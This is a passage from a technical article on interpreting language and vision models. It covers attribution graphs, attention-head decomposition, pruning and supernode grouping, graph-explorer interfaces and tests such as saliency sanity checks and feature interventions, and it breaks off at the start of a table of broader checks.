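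An attribution graph leaves out features that were kept inactive, along with the inhibition that kept them inactive. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of zero and receives 1.2 from features that are active on any question and −1.5 from a feature for a familiar name. The total is −0.3, so the "can't answer" feature stays off, and the graph omits both the feature and the −1.5. The definition of attribution in the *circuit-tracer* library has the same limit because it covers only features with nonzero activations. The 2018 formula also has this limit because it multiplies activation by gradient. If a neuron's activation is 0, the result is 0, even if the classifier would have chosen a different category had the neuron been active.

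Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but finding a relevant one among tens of millions is harder. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a question about Michael Jordan and the same question about the made-up "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active on at least one of them. This works when someone can think of a suitable second prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

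### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Fixes to attribution graphs since 2025 have concentrated on attention. Kamath and colleagues broke attention scores down into pairs of query and key features, but to make this breakdown useful in a graph, they also had to find which heads accounted for each edge.

This is difficult when features are far apart, because information can pass through a different sequence of heads on the way. In a model with 32 heads per layer, where information can also bypass the heads in any layer, ten layers allow more than a quadrillion routes. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. Each head's share of an edge is then:

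head loading = aₛ × aₜ × (vₜᵀ O V vₛ) × attention weight

The v's are the two features' directions, and O and V are the matrices the head uses to transform what it moves. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the middle factor is 0.5, a head with an attention weight of 0.8 contributes 2.4, and one with a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.3. A reader would inspect the first head's feature pairs and probably ignore the second's.

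Kamath and colleagues had also tried designs that kept the transcoders, and so kept the edges through the MLPs linear, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

The method recovered the missing half of the Aunt Sally explanation. Heads that carry "Aunt" to the next word mostly match a feature for first names at "Sally" with a feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the later search combined at least two independent matches. One pairs "Mary" with a token that follows "Mary", and another pairs names of aunts and uncles with each other. An interface that showed only the strongest pair would make the search look simpler than it is.

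On the multiple-choice prompt, the important heads tended to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, the researchers weakened these features at the right option and added them at a wrong one, which changed the model's answer. They could not establish how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs that came from the question.

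In one example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the decisive feature receives strong inputs from features at "banana", so even correct edges would barely distinguish the two cases without information about the attention heads that carry those inputs. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one only in these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

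A query and a key with 100 active features each have 10,000 feature pairs. To describe these interactions more concisely, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divide the space shared by queries and keys into a small number of interpretable parts. Attention is high when a query and a key align within one of these parts.

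### Replacing the heads themselves

Listing pairs for each head assumes that heads are sensible units. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They point out that an earlier attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads failed for more than 90% of them, and propose that heads, like neurons, hold several functions in superposition.

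Their replacement is low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, the source of the triangles in Neuronpedia's graphs. The researchers belong to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Lorsa uses many more heads than the original layer and activates few of them at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads stand in for the 32 in each layer, with 128 active per token. Each one writes along a single direction, so one number describes its activation at token i:

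zᵢ = sum over tokens j up to i of (attention from i to j) × vⱼ

Here vⱼ is what the head reads at token j. If a head attends to two earlier tokens with weights of 0.7 and 0.2 and reads 4 and 1 there, its activation is 2.8 + 0.2 = 3. A dashboard can therefore shade each earlier token by its contribution. The shading is a kind of saliency map for text that explains one small unit instead of the whole output.

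On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads read the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In automated tests, the heads scored about as well on interpretability as sparse autoencoder features. Of 24 comparisons across the layers of a small model, Lorsa scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and tied in 15.

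OpenMOSS calls the combination of transcoder features and Lorsa heads a complete replacement model, and Neuronpedia offers graphs of one for Qwen3-1.7B, as Lin and colleagues describe. The reader can follow a path through attention without leaving the graph, but the computation that determines where Lorsa heads attend is no simpler than the original model's. When He and colleagues tried to simplify this computation, performance dropped sharply, so they kept queries and keys at their full size and let groups of heads share them.

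### Looking at one head across many texts

An explanation from one prompt may describe only a small part of what an attention head does. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to check this. A scatter plot arranges all the heads by measures such as how often each one performs induction, and the user picks a head with an extreme value. The tool then shows the head's attention on many texts and breaks down any pair of tokens into features.

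In a text that strongly activated one induction head, the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction relies on an earlier copy of the same word, but "gleam" had not appeared before. The features showed that the head was matching the "ee" sound at the ends of lines. It then copied what it found in the usual way.

Another head, known from earlier research for measuring the width of lines, also connected the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and, for example, "776". The head attended strongly for the years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. Neither the attention patterns nor the pairs of features had revealed this limit, which the researchers found by trying one year after another.

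The label "answer selection" accurately described how the head picked the right answer in the multiple-choice example, but it was too narrow for the head's overall behaviour. None of the head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, and it also found relevant content when the model labelled the sentiment of a text or tracked the speakers in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is a single general behaviour, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test it on every example.

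They had more success with part of the head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" in the text about Zambia. They wrote 185 sentences that each claimed five cities were in the same country when one was not. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's query and key weights change this similarity to −0.47, while the similarity for cities in other countries stays close to zero. But many of the head's examples from real text did not clearly fit the pattern.

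Luger and colleagues are less convinced than the OpenMOSS team (He et al.) that functions are spread across several attention heads, and they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The OpenMOSS team reports that about a quarter of its Lorsa heads correspond to several original heads. One of these Lorsa heads repeats the word "you" and draws almost equally on two original heads. But each of those two performs induction on its own, so the example is better evidence that heads share work than that some functions can't be found in any single head.

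Lorsa may also divide attention too finely. Because each of its heads writes in only one direction, Luger and colleagues expect it to split a general behaviour such as induction into many units. The catalogue in the Lorsa paper fits this prediction, with separate induction heads for "you", "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian. Luger and colleagues suggest trying methods like Lorsa first on early heads that people already understand. One such head handles line breaks, long words and years, and the test would show whether the method finds a separate unit for each.

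## Pruning, grouping and detail on demand: making a graph readable

An attribution graph with a million edges can be useless to a reader even if every edge is correct. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* addressed a smaller version of this problem. Olah and colleagues thought that even the channels of a single layer could overwhelm a viewer, but they had reason to believe that a "human-scale" summary was possible. An overview can group the many channels and positions that respond together and leave out those that barely respond.

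### Groups calculated for one photograph

Their method was non-negative matrix factorization. Software first flattens a layer's block of activations into a table A, with one row for each position in the photograph and one column for each channel. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

A ≈ S × D

If the designer asks for k groups, S has k columns and D has k rows. Each column of S gives one group's strength at every position, and the matching row of D gives that group's mixture of channels. The software chooses non-negative numbers for both tables that make the squared difference between A and S × D as small as possible.

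These invented activations show how it works:

| Position | Floppy-ear channel | Fur channel | Grass channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cheek | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. One mixes the floppy-ear and fur channels in the ratio 2 to 1, with a strength of 2 at the ear and 1 at the cheek. The other contains only the grass channel, with a strength of 3 on the lawn. The viewer sees two items instead of nine numbers, and each item shows what the network detected and where. Real activations don't divide this neatly, so a few groups always lose some information.

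The ban on negative numbers suits a network that uses ReLU, because its activations are never negative. The ban makes the groups less efficient at reproducing the table, but Olah and colleagues found that the groups seemed more independent and more meaningful than those formed without it.

Designers can also choose whether to factorize activations, gradients or attributions. Groups based on activations summarize what the network detected, those based on gradients summarize what would change its output, and those based on attributions summarize what caused its present output. In the example, the lawn should have its own group if the aim is to show what the network detected. If grass had almost no effect on the score for "Labrador retriever", the lawn would nearly disappear from groups based on attributions. The article's diagram uses activations, but a designer could also balance the three.

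Each set of groups fits only one photograph. In a picture of a cat, the fur channel might be active without the floppy-ear channel, so a group that mixes them 2 to 1 would describe the cat badly. Software therefore has to calculate new groups for each image, and a viewer can't learn a fixed set.

Groups calculated separately for two layers may also have little to do with each other. To make an earlier layer's groups combine naturally into those of a later layer, the researchers split up each activation before factorizing. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6, and its attribution is 2 to a later "dog's head" group and −1 to a later "lawn" group. The software ignores the minus sign and divides the 6 in a 2-to-1 ratio, into 4 and 2. It then factorizes the enlarged table and merges the duplicate entries again. The groups appear in a Sankey diagram, a chart with bands connecting the items in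 one column to those in the next.

One drawback is that the method tends to create separate groups when the same channel has different attributions in different parts of the photograph. The researchers were not sure that their way of making layers compatible was the best one, and they expected someone to replace it.

### Pruning by influence

Language-model graphs need much more reduction. For the acronym prompt that the model completes with "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues start by removing the nodes and edges that matter least to that output. Their pruning algorithm has five steps:

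1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, so that inhibition counts as much as support.
2. Divide the edges entering each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting table A.
3. Add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. A path's strength is the product of its edges in A.
4. Score each node by its total influence on the possible next tokens, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Keep the highest-scoring nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence.
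5. Score each remaining edge by its value in A times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the edges that account for about 98% of the total.

Step 3 sounds endless, since a graph has a huge number of paths, but a standard formula gives the answer at once:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A covers paths of one edge, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on. I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

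Counting indirect paths can change which features look important. Suppose the output receives 3 from feature B and −1 from feature C. After the first two steps, these edges are 0.75 and 0.25. Feature A has no edge to the output but supplies three quarters of B's input, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. That is more than twice C's influence of 0.25, although a ranking by direct edges would put A last. On 20 test prompts, this influence score was a better predictor of how much removing a feature would change the output than the feature's direct edge or its activation.

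The algorithm typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For another acronym prompt, in which the model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG", they published graphs at four settings:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
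| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Here the completeness score treats pruned nodes as unexplained, like error nodes. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by only 0.04. Removing the next 82 nodes lowers it by 0.13, and removing another 28, which leaves 27, lowers it by 0.12. The first 99 nodes can therefore be removed with little loss, but below 55 nodes each removal lowers the score noticeably. By this measure, the 27-node graph leaves over 40% unexplained.

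For long prompts, calculating the full graph and then discarding most of it wastes a lot of computation. The software can instead build the graph outwards from the output. It repeatedly picks the most influential unexplored nodes and calculates their incoming edges, stopping at a chosen number of nodes.

Pruning closely resembles the filtering in the 2018 figure comparing two categories, which selected channels by their estimated effect on the output. The 2025 method also traces effects through the chain of features in between. Neither method makes the remaining items easier to understand. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and many of the nodes seem redundant.

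### Supernodes

In the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues merge the three features for "Digital" into one supernode, which appears as a single box. The differences between the three features don't matter on this prompt, because they all have positive edges to the same later nodes. The box for saying D as the first letter, "say D_", contains six features, and "say _A" contains one.

The boxes also make an intermediate step easy to see. "Digital" and "Analytics" both support a box called "say DA_", which supports "say DAG".

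Arrows between boxes also need a rule, since adding up all the edges would give large boxes too much weight. The researchers calculate a weighted average:

edge(S→T) = sum over t in T of [ext(t) × (sum over s in S of A(t, s))] / sum over t in T of ext(t)

A(t, s) is the share of feature t's input that comes from feature s, and ext(t) is the share that comes from outside t's own box. Suppose that T contains two features. The first gets all its input from outside the box, including 60% from S. The second gets 80% of its input from the first and only 10% from S. A plain average would be 35%, but weighting by ext(t) gives (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2, or about 52%. The result rightly depends mainly on the feature that brings information into the box.

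The researchers follow no fixed rule for which features share a box. They group features that respond to similar text, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges, depending on the claim the diagram is meant to illustrate. They generally want the features in a box to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering the features' decoder directions or their connections in the graph, but no automated method could produce the full range of groups they needed.

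This is plausible, because whether features count as similar depends on what the researcher wants to explain. In an acronym, the three "Digital" features are interchangeable. If the model had to reproduce the word's capitalization, the difference between a feature for "Digital" and one for "digital" could be the whole explanation. Software can't infer the researcher's goal from the decoder directions or the graph's edges.

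Some supernodes group features that are only loosely related. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode combines features for the name "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, along with features that also respond to unrelated concepts. Its label is much more specific than its contents.

### Three ways to automate the grouping

Grouping by hand is slow. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating one graph takes a researcher one to two hours. Between November 2025 and August 2026, three papers proposed ways to automate the grouping. The methods differ mainly in the evidence they use to group units.

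The approach most like the 2018 factorization uses the network's own numbers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, applied it to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which they had earlier found small circuits made of neurons. For each neuron on each prompt, they calculate two lists. One gives the contribution of every word in the prompt to the neuron's activation, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to each likely next token. Two neurons are similar if both pairs of lists match:

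similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the cosine similarity of the first pair of lists and b is the cosine similarity of the second pair, with negative values set to zero. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the similarity is 0.45. If a is 0.9 and b is −0.5, the similarity is zero. A simple average would give 0.2 in that case, even though the two neurons respond to the same words but have opposite effects. The software averages the similarities over all the prompts on which both neurons appear, then clusters the neurons.

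If neurons with opposite effects shared a box, they would cancel each other out and make the box look unimportant. With 64 clusters, the method put almost no such opposites together, while three standard clustering methods did so in 10% to 23% of pairs. However, the clusters were not very distinct, scoring 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight and well-separated groups. Arora and colleagues still choose the number of clusters by hand, so the grouping depends partly on their judgement.

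Tests of the whole system used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering this takes two steps, or hops, because the model must first identify Texas and then find its capital, Austin. The system produced recognizable clusters for Dallas and Texas and for capital cities. Switching off the Dallas and Texas cluster reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

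Another approach is to give the model more text. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, worked with Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model picks out the concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them, called probes, with similar wording.
2. Software records where in each probe every feature is most active.
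3. Fixed rules give each feature one of four roles: detecting one particular word, detecting a family of related words, responding diffusely to a relationship, or promoting a word that comes next.
4. Software names each feature after the relevant word and merges features with the same role and name.

In one example, a feature peaks at "is" on the Dallas prompt, so it looks like a detector for the word "is". On the probes it also peaks at "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". The method therefore names it "Say (capital)", a role that a researcher could not have inferred from the original prompt alone. Researchers can trace every decision to a specific threshold, so mistakes are easy to find and correct.

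For the Dallas graph, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83. A version that someone had grouped by hand on Neuronpedia used 21 features in five supernodes and had a completeness of 0.70. The automated version explains more but uses more than 20 times as many features. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reader inspects the features inside each supernode.

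Birardi and Paulo also used the groups to change the model's answers, for example by weakening the features for one state and strengthening those for another. The model switched to the intended capital in 72.8% of pairs on questions about US states, but to the intended first name in only 18.9% of pairs on questions about painters. The software searched for the best strength and combination of groups for each pair, so these percentages are best cases. Randomly chosen features, tuned with the same kind of search, rarely produced the intended answer on either set of questions.

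Patel and colleagues took the simplest approach and had a language model sort the features by their descriptions. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, first describes each feature from five text excerpts and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. It then proposes named groups from the prompt and the 50 most influential features, and assigns the other features in batches of 50. A final pass merges groups that mean the same thing on this prompt and removes irrelevant ones.

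The grouping method produced a group for the correct intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-hop questions. That step was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. In two of the remaining cases, the graph contained a suitable feature but the method did not group it, and in the third the pruned graph contained no suitable feature. The result is strong, but the task is easy because the researcher knows in advance which group to look for, and the features in it tend to have descriptions that name the state or country.

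The researchers also compared their groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read a description of each group and had to pick, from ten texts, the five that activated the group's features. It was right 81.8% of the time for the human groups and 81.7% for groups that the method made from the 50 most influential features. In a second test, the model had to pick the one feature description out of ten that belonged to the group. It was right 80.8% of the time for the automated groups and 66.6% for the human groups. This test favours the automated groups because the method forms groups by comparing descriptions. People may group features that play the same role in the graph even if their descriptions look different, which would lower the human groups' score on this test.

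The method costs five cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with 585 features, which makes it practical to annotate graphs before anyone knows whether they are interesting. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, which would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours by hand, then had a stronger model select ten for people to review. Two of the ten seemed interesting. In one, the prompt broke off while describing a highway that followed "the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River".

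The method ignores each feature's layer, position in the prompt and edges, so it can't identify which features have the same role in the graph. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier researchers had found. Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem when labelling features by hand. From text excerpts, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label by checking the feature against every two-digit sum.

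### What each kind of grouping costs

| Method | Two units belong together if | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*) | They respond at the same positions | One photograph |
| Supernodes by hand (Ameisen and colleagues) | They share whatever matters to the explanation | One prompt |
| Clustering (Arora and colleagues) | The same words activate them and they affect the same outputs | A set of prompts |
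| Probe prompting (Birardi and Paulo) | Fixed rules give them the same role and name | One prompt and its probes |
| Grouping by description (Patel and colleagues) | A language model judges their descriptions to be equivalent on the prompt | One prompt |

Factorization is more objective than hand grouping in that someone else can repeat it with the same settings. Designers still choose the number of groups and whether to factor activations, gradients or attributions, so two of them could explain the same photograph differently. But each can state those choices in a sentence. Ameisen and colleagues describe hand grouping as inherently somewhat subjective. They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to check them, which means opening a supernode's features and judging them one by one.

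Factorization also takes less work than grouping features by hand, although a person still has to interpret each group. Someone grouping by hand does part of that interpretation along the way, because deciding that three features belong together usually requires working out what they do. The result is a named step in an explanation, whereas factorization produces a mixture of channels that may or may not match a step.

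Factorization and grouping into supernodes both lose information, but only factorization comes with a measure of the loss, which is the difference between the original table and its reconstruction. Factorization can also split a channel between groups, while a feature is either in a supernode or not. The published supernode diagrams lose even more because the researchers deliberately leave out parts they consider necessary but boring, such as features that recognize a maths problem. They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these reduced diagrams explain, so a diagram can't be assumed to be as complete as the pruned graph it was drawn from.

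Per-prompt supernodes share a limitation with the 2018 groups. Because of feature splitting, boxes with the same label may contain different features on different prompts, so it is hard to tell whether the model is using the same mechanism. Clustering over a set of prompts, as Arora and colleagues do, is better suited to determining this, at least for similar prompts.

For now, automation is probably best used to produce a first draft. Software can sort hundreds of features and find graphs worth reading, and a person can then split or merge the boxes that matter to a particular claim.

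### The screen

The interactive graph is designed for readers who want to check such boxes. It places the prompt's tokens along the bottom and the possible next tokens at the top. Each feature sits above the token where it is active, at a height that corresponds to its layer, so an explanation generally runs upwards and to the right. *circuit-tracer*, the open-source library for making these graphs, divides the screen into four panes:

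- The whole pruned graph, with a control for filtering it further.
- A list of the nodes that contribute most to the selected node and of those it affects most.
- The selected feature's dashboard, with excerpts, promoted tokens and a space for the user's own label.
- A subgraph of the nodes that the user has pinned, which can be merged into supernodes.

To trace the answer "DAG", a reader might click on the output and select a "say DAG" feature from the list of its inputs. The dashboard then shows the evidence for that description, and the list changes to show what activated the feature. The reader pins the feature and repeats the process with one of its inputs until the path reaches words in the prompt. The pinned nodes stay on the screen, so the reader doesn't have to remember the path. At the end, the fourth pane contains a small diagram like those in the published papers.

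Most of these interactions have a counterpart from 2018:

| Action in the graph explorer | Result | 2018 counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Hover over a node | Its description or dashboard appears | Hovering over a channel shows where it is active |
| Click on a node | Its strongest inputs and outputs appear | Clicking on a channel shows related channels in lower and higher layers |
| Change the filter | Less influential nodes disappear | The designer filters channels by attribution |
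| Pin and merge nodes | A simplified graph appears | The designer calculates groups and links them across layers |
| Write a label | The node or supernode gets a name | None |

Clicking to trace is the closest match between the two interfaces, since the user asks the same question about a unit and gets the same kind of answer. Hovering has changed more. In 2018 it added a channel's location to a picture that was always visible. The graph always shows a node's location, and hovering brings up the excerpts that convey its meaning, which take up too much space to display for every node at once.

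The last two rows show that the 2018 interfaces presented a finished summary for the viewer to explore, while the graph explorer gives users the material to build their own. The explorer's approach suits researchers who are forming a hypothesis, but a newcomer who opens an unannotated graph sees hundreds of unlabelled dots and has to know where to start.

### Who can make a graph

Ameisen and colleagues released the code for their interface under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and change it. The public version is simpler than their internal one, where researchers can rearrange a grid of analysis tools and resize it to show dozens or thousands of features. They left out several of these tools because the public version is meant mainly for inspecting graphs that already have labels.

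*circuit-tracer* combines that interface with code for computing and testing graphs. A few lines of Python load a model and its transcoders, trace a prompt and open the result in a browser. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two tokens' scores, for example to see why a model scored "are" above "is".

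Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps parts of them on disk until it needs them. This lets it handle models with up to 14 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source work. Small models also run on Google Colab, a service that provides computing power through a web page.

Neuronpedia runs the library behind its own web interface, so people who don't program can make graphs there. In the library's interface, the page address records all the user's pins, groups and labels. A researcher can send a colleague the annotated graph as a link, much as visitors to OpenAI's Microscope could link to a single neuron. Software can also read the groups, called supernodes, from the address, so groups that a user made by eye can be used directly in experiments on the model.

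Attribution graphs are now much easier to access than to read. Ameisen and colleagues say that, even with these aids, their graphs are still complex and take considerable time and effort to understand. They also find the graphs hard to summarize, and say their published examples simplify an understanding that was already incomplete. They hope that better replacement models, pruning and visualization will help.

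## Testing whether the interfaces tell the truth

Pruning, grouping and labels make a graph easier to read, but the graph can still misrepresent the model. Near its end, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* addressed this risk by setting a standard that people who explore an interface should not come away with false beliefs about the network. Mackinlay had proposed a similar principle for data visualization in 1986.

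An interface can mislead people by displaying something wrong about the network, or by displaying accurate information that they misinterpret. For example, a viewer may mistake a heatmap of where a detector responded for a map of how much it mattered.

Olah and colleagues had doubts about their own designs. They asked whether a neuron keeps roughly the same meaning from one image to the next, whether its synthesized picture conveys that meaning, and whether anyone should trust the existing attribution methods. They thought interfaces could make these uncertainties visible, for instance by showing several pictures for one neuron or how far an attribution depends on the path used to calculate it. They also thought a detector can be useful even if it sometimes misfires, and that the misfires can be interesting in themselves.

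### Heatmaps from untrained networks

Seven months later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, gave people a good reason to share the second doubt. They asked what a saliency map looks like when the network has learned nothing useful, and ran two experiments to find out:

- In the model test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, either step by step from the output layer downwards or in one layer at a time. They then compared the new saliency maps with the originals.
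- In the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them "right", which it could do only by memorizing them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests. Maps from plain gradients did, as did maps from GradCAM, which scores positions in the last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers had random weights. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained network. The outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the category "junco", so a viewer has no reason to suspect that the map doesn't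 depend on what the network learned about juncos.

The result for input times gradient matters most here, because the 2018 interfaces use the same product in hidden layers. On Inception v3, a later version of GoogLeNet, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once.

Multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient can preserve the shape of the image even when the gradients are random. Suppose a background pixel has the value 0 and a pixel on a handwritten digit has the value 1. With gradients of 2 and 3, their attributions are 0 and 3. With random gradients of −4 and −1, they are 0 and −1. The background stays blank and the digit stays visible, whatever the network has learned. The experiments covered maps drawn on the input, so they don't test the hidden-layer interfaces directly, but the same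 arithmetic applies there. An inactive detector always gets an attribution of zero, so a plausible pattern of bright and blank areas is little evidence that the gradients are meaningful.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result of the model test depends on the images. It used artificial images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. One network learned to name a shape, for instance, and another to name a digit. On these tasks, plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and produced visibly different maps for a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. This weakens the original ranking of methods but not the case for comparing a display with one from an untrained network. The researchers also knew what a correct map should highlight in the artificial images, which is not known for photographs.

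### Changing the model and watching the effect

The main addition of the language-model tools is the intervention. Instead of relying on an estimate of what a unit contributes, a researcher can change its activation and see whether the rest of the model responds as the display predicts. Ameisen and colleagues use a version called constrained patching, which has four steps:

1. Pick a feature or supernode, and read off the graph which later features and output tokens should change.
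2. Multiply its activation by a chosen factor. A factor of −1 replaces the activation with its opposite.
3. Work out the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers, and hold them at those values.
4. Run the original model onwards from the end of that range, with its attention patterns fixed, and compare the result with the prediction.

The third step is necessary because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and what it writes in layer 2 may already cause part of what it writes in layer 3. Software that added the change at every layer as the model ran could therefore count the same effect twice.

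On the acronym prompt, suppressing the features for "Digital", "Analytics" or "Group" weakened the features for saying that word's first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", as expected from the graph. In the Michael Jordan example, suppressing the features for his name or those for "sport" greatly reduced the score for "basketball", but suppressing one group had little effect on the other. This supports the graph, in which the two groups affect the output by separate paths.

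These tests are less demanding than they sound. If the graph shows that feature A directly activates B, which activates C, then suppressing A with attention fixed is almost guaranteed to weaken B, so the real test is whether C weakens too. The researchers also usually change several features at once and report the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

The researchers also choose how strongly to change a feature. Setting it to zero often does too little, so they push it below zero. Reversing the single "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the acronym, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear one. When they activate an inactive feature, they often make it much stronger than it normally gets. They suspect they need the extra strength because their features capture only part of each mechanism. A successful intervention is therefore decent evidence of an effect's direction but weak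 evidence of its size.

The same caution applies to steering, which uses interventions to change how a model behaves. A feature that makes the model talk about basketball when strengthened may still have played no part in an ordinary answer about basketball, where its activation was much lower.

### What happens inside 36 + 59

Addition is the clearest test of how well people read these displays, because the correct answers are known. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it correctly completes with 95. They then ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and drew an operand plot for each feature, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. Each point shows how active the feature was on that sum. A feature that depends on the total appears as diagonal lines, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular grid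 of points. For these prompts, the plot completely describes what the feature does.

The graph shows the model working on the size of the answer and its last digit in parallel:

- Features for the approximate size of each number, such as "about 30" and "about 59", lead to features for the approximate sum, including one for sums near 92.
- Features for the last digits, "_6" and "_9", activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates one for sums ending in 5.
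- The two results combine in a feature for sums ending in 95, which supports the answer.

The "_6 + _9" feature works like an entry in a lookup table, and a short argument shows why the model needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of a part that depends on the first number and a part that depends on the second:

input(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)

It follows that:

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

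Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each of two numbers and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active whenever the numbers sum to 5, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together exceed twice the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, making the feature active for a sum of 4 or 6. A feature therefore cannot detect a sum in a single step from the two numbers and has to build on features for particular combinations.

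The researchers had mistaken a "_6 + _9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5, because they relied on the text that followed its activations in the usual excerpts. The excerpts could hardly have revealed the mistake, since a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 always gives a sum ending in 5. On the operand plot, a feature for sums ending in 5 would be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 problems, in diagonal lines, while one that needs a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 would be active on only 100, in a grid.

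This was one of many mistakes. The researchers also mixed up features that track a number's size at different levels of precision. In other cases they could not tell whether a feature responded only to a few numbers or those numbers were just common in the dataset. They were experts using displays they had helped design, and the subject had exact answers. They ask how much worse the problem must be for dozens of gradations of refusal, which can't be checked on a grid.

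They then tested the graph by reversing the activations of its supernodes. Suppressing "_6" weakened everything on the last-digit route, including "_6 + _9" and the feature for sums ending in 5, but left the size features mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98. When they suppressed "_9" instead, it answered 91. The second result counts against explaining the 8 in 98 as the last digit of 9 + 9, with the model adding 9 to itself once the 6 is gone. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should have made it add 6 to itself and answer 92.

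Both wrong answers fit the graph, which predicts that the answer will stay about the right size but have the wrong last digit. It doesn't predict which wrong digit will appear. The explanation about adding 9 to itself went beyond the graph. Someone who had seen only the first experiment would probably have believed it, but it failed on the next case.

The opposite intervention is better evidence for the two routes. Suppressing the approximate-size features of either number weakened the later size features but did not affect the last-digit route. If the interventions damaged the model's arithmetic in general, they would not each affect mainly one route. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" feature spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, and suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely.

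### Checks across many prompts

A few well-chosen examples can't show how often attribution graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader checks on their 18-layer research model. Each measures something different, and none is a general accuracy score.

| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
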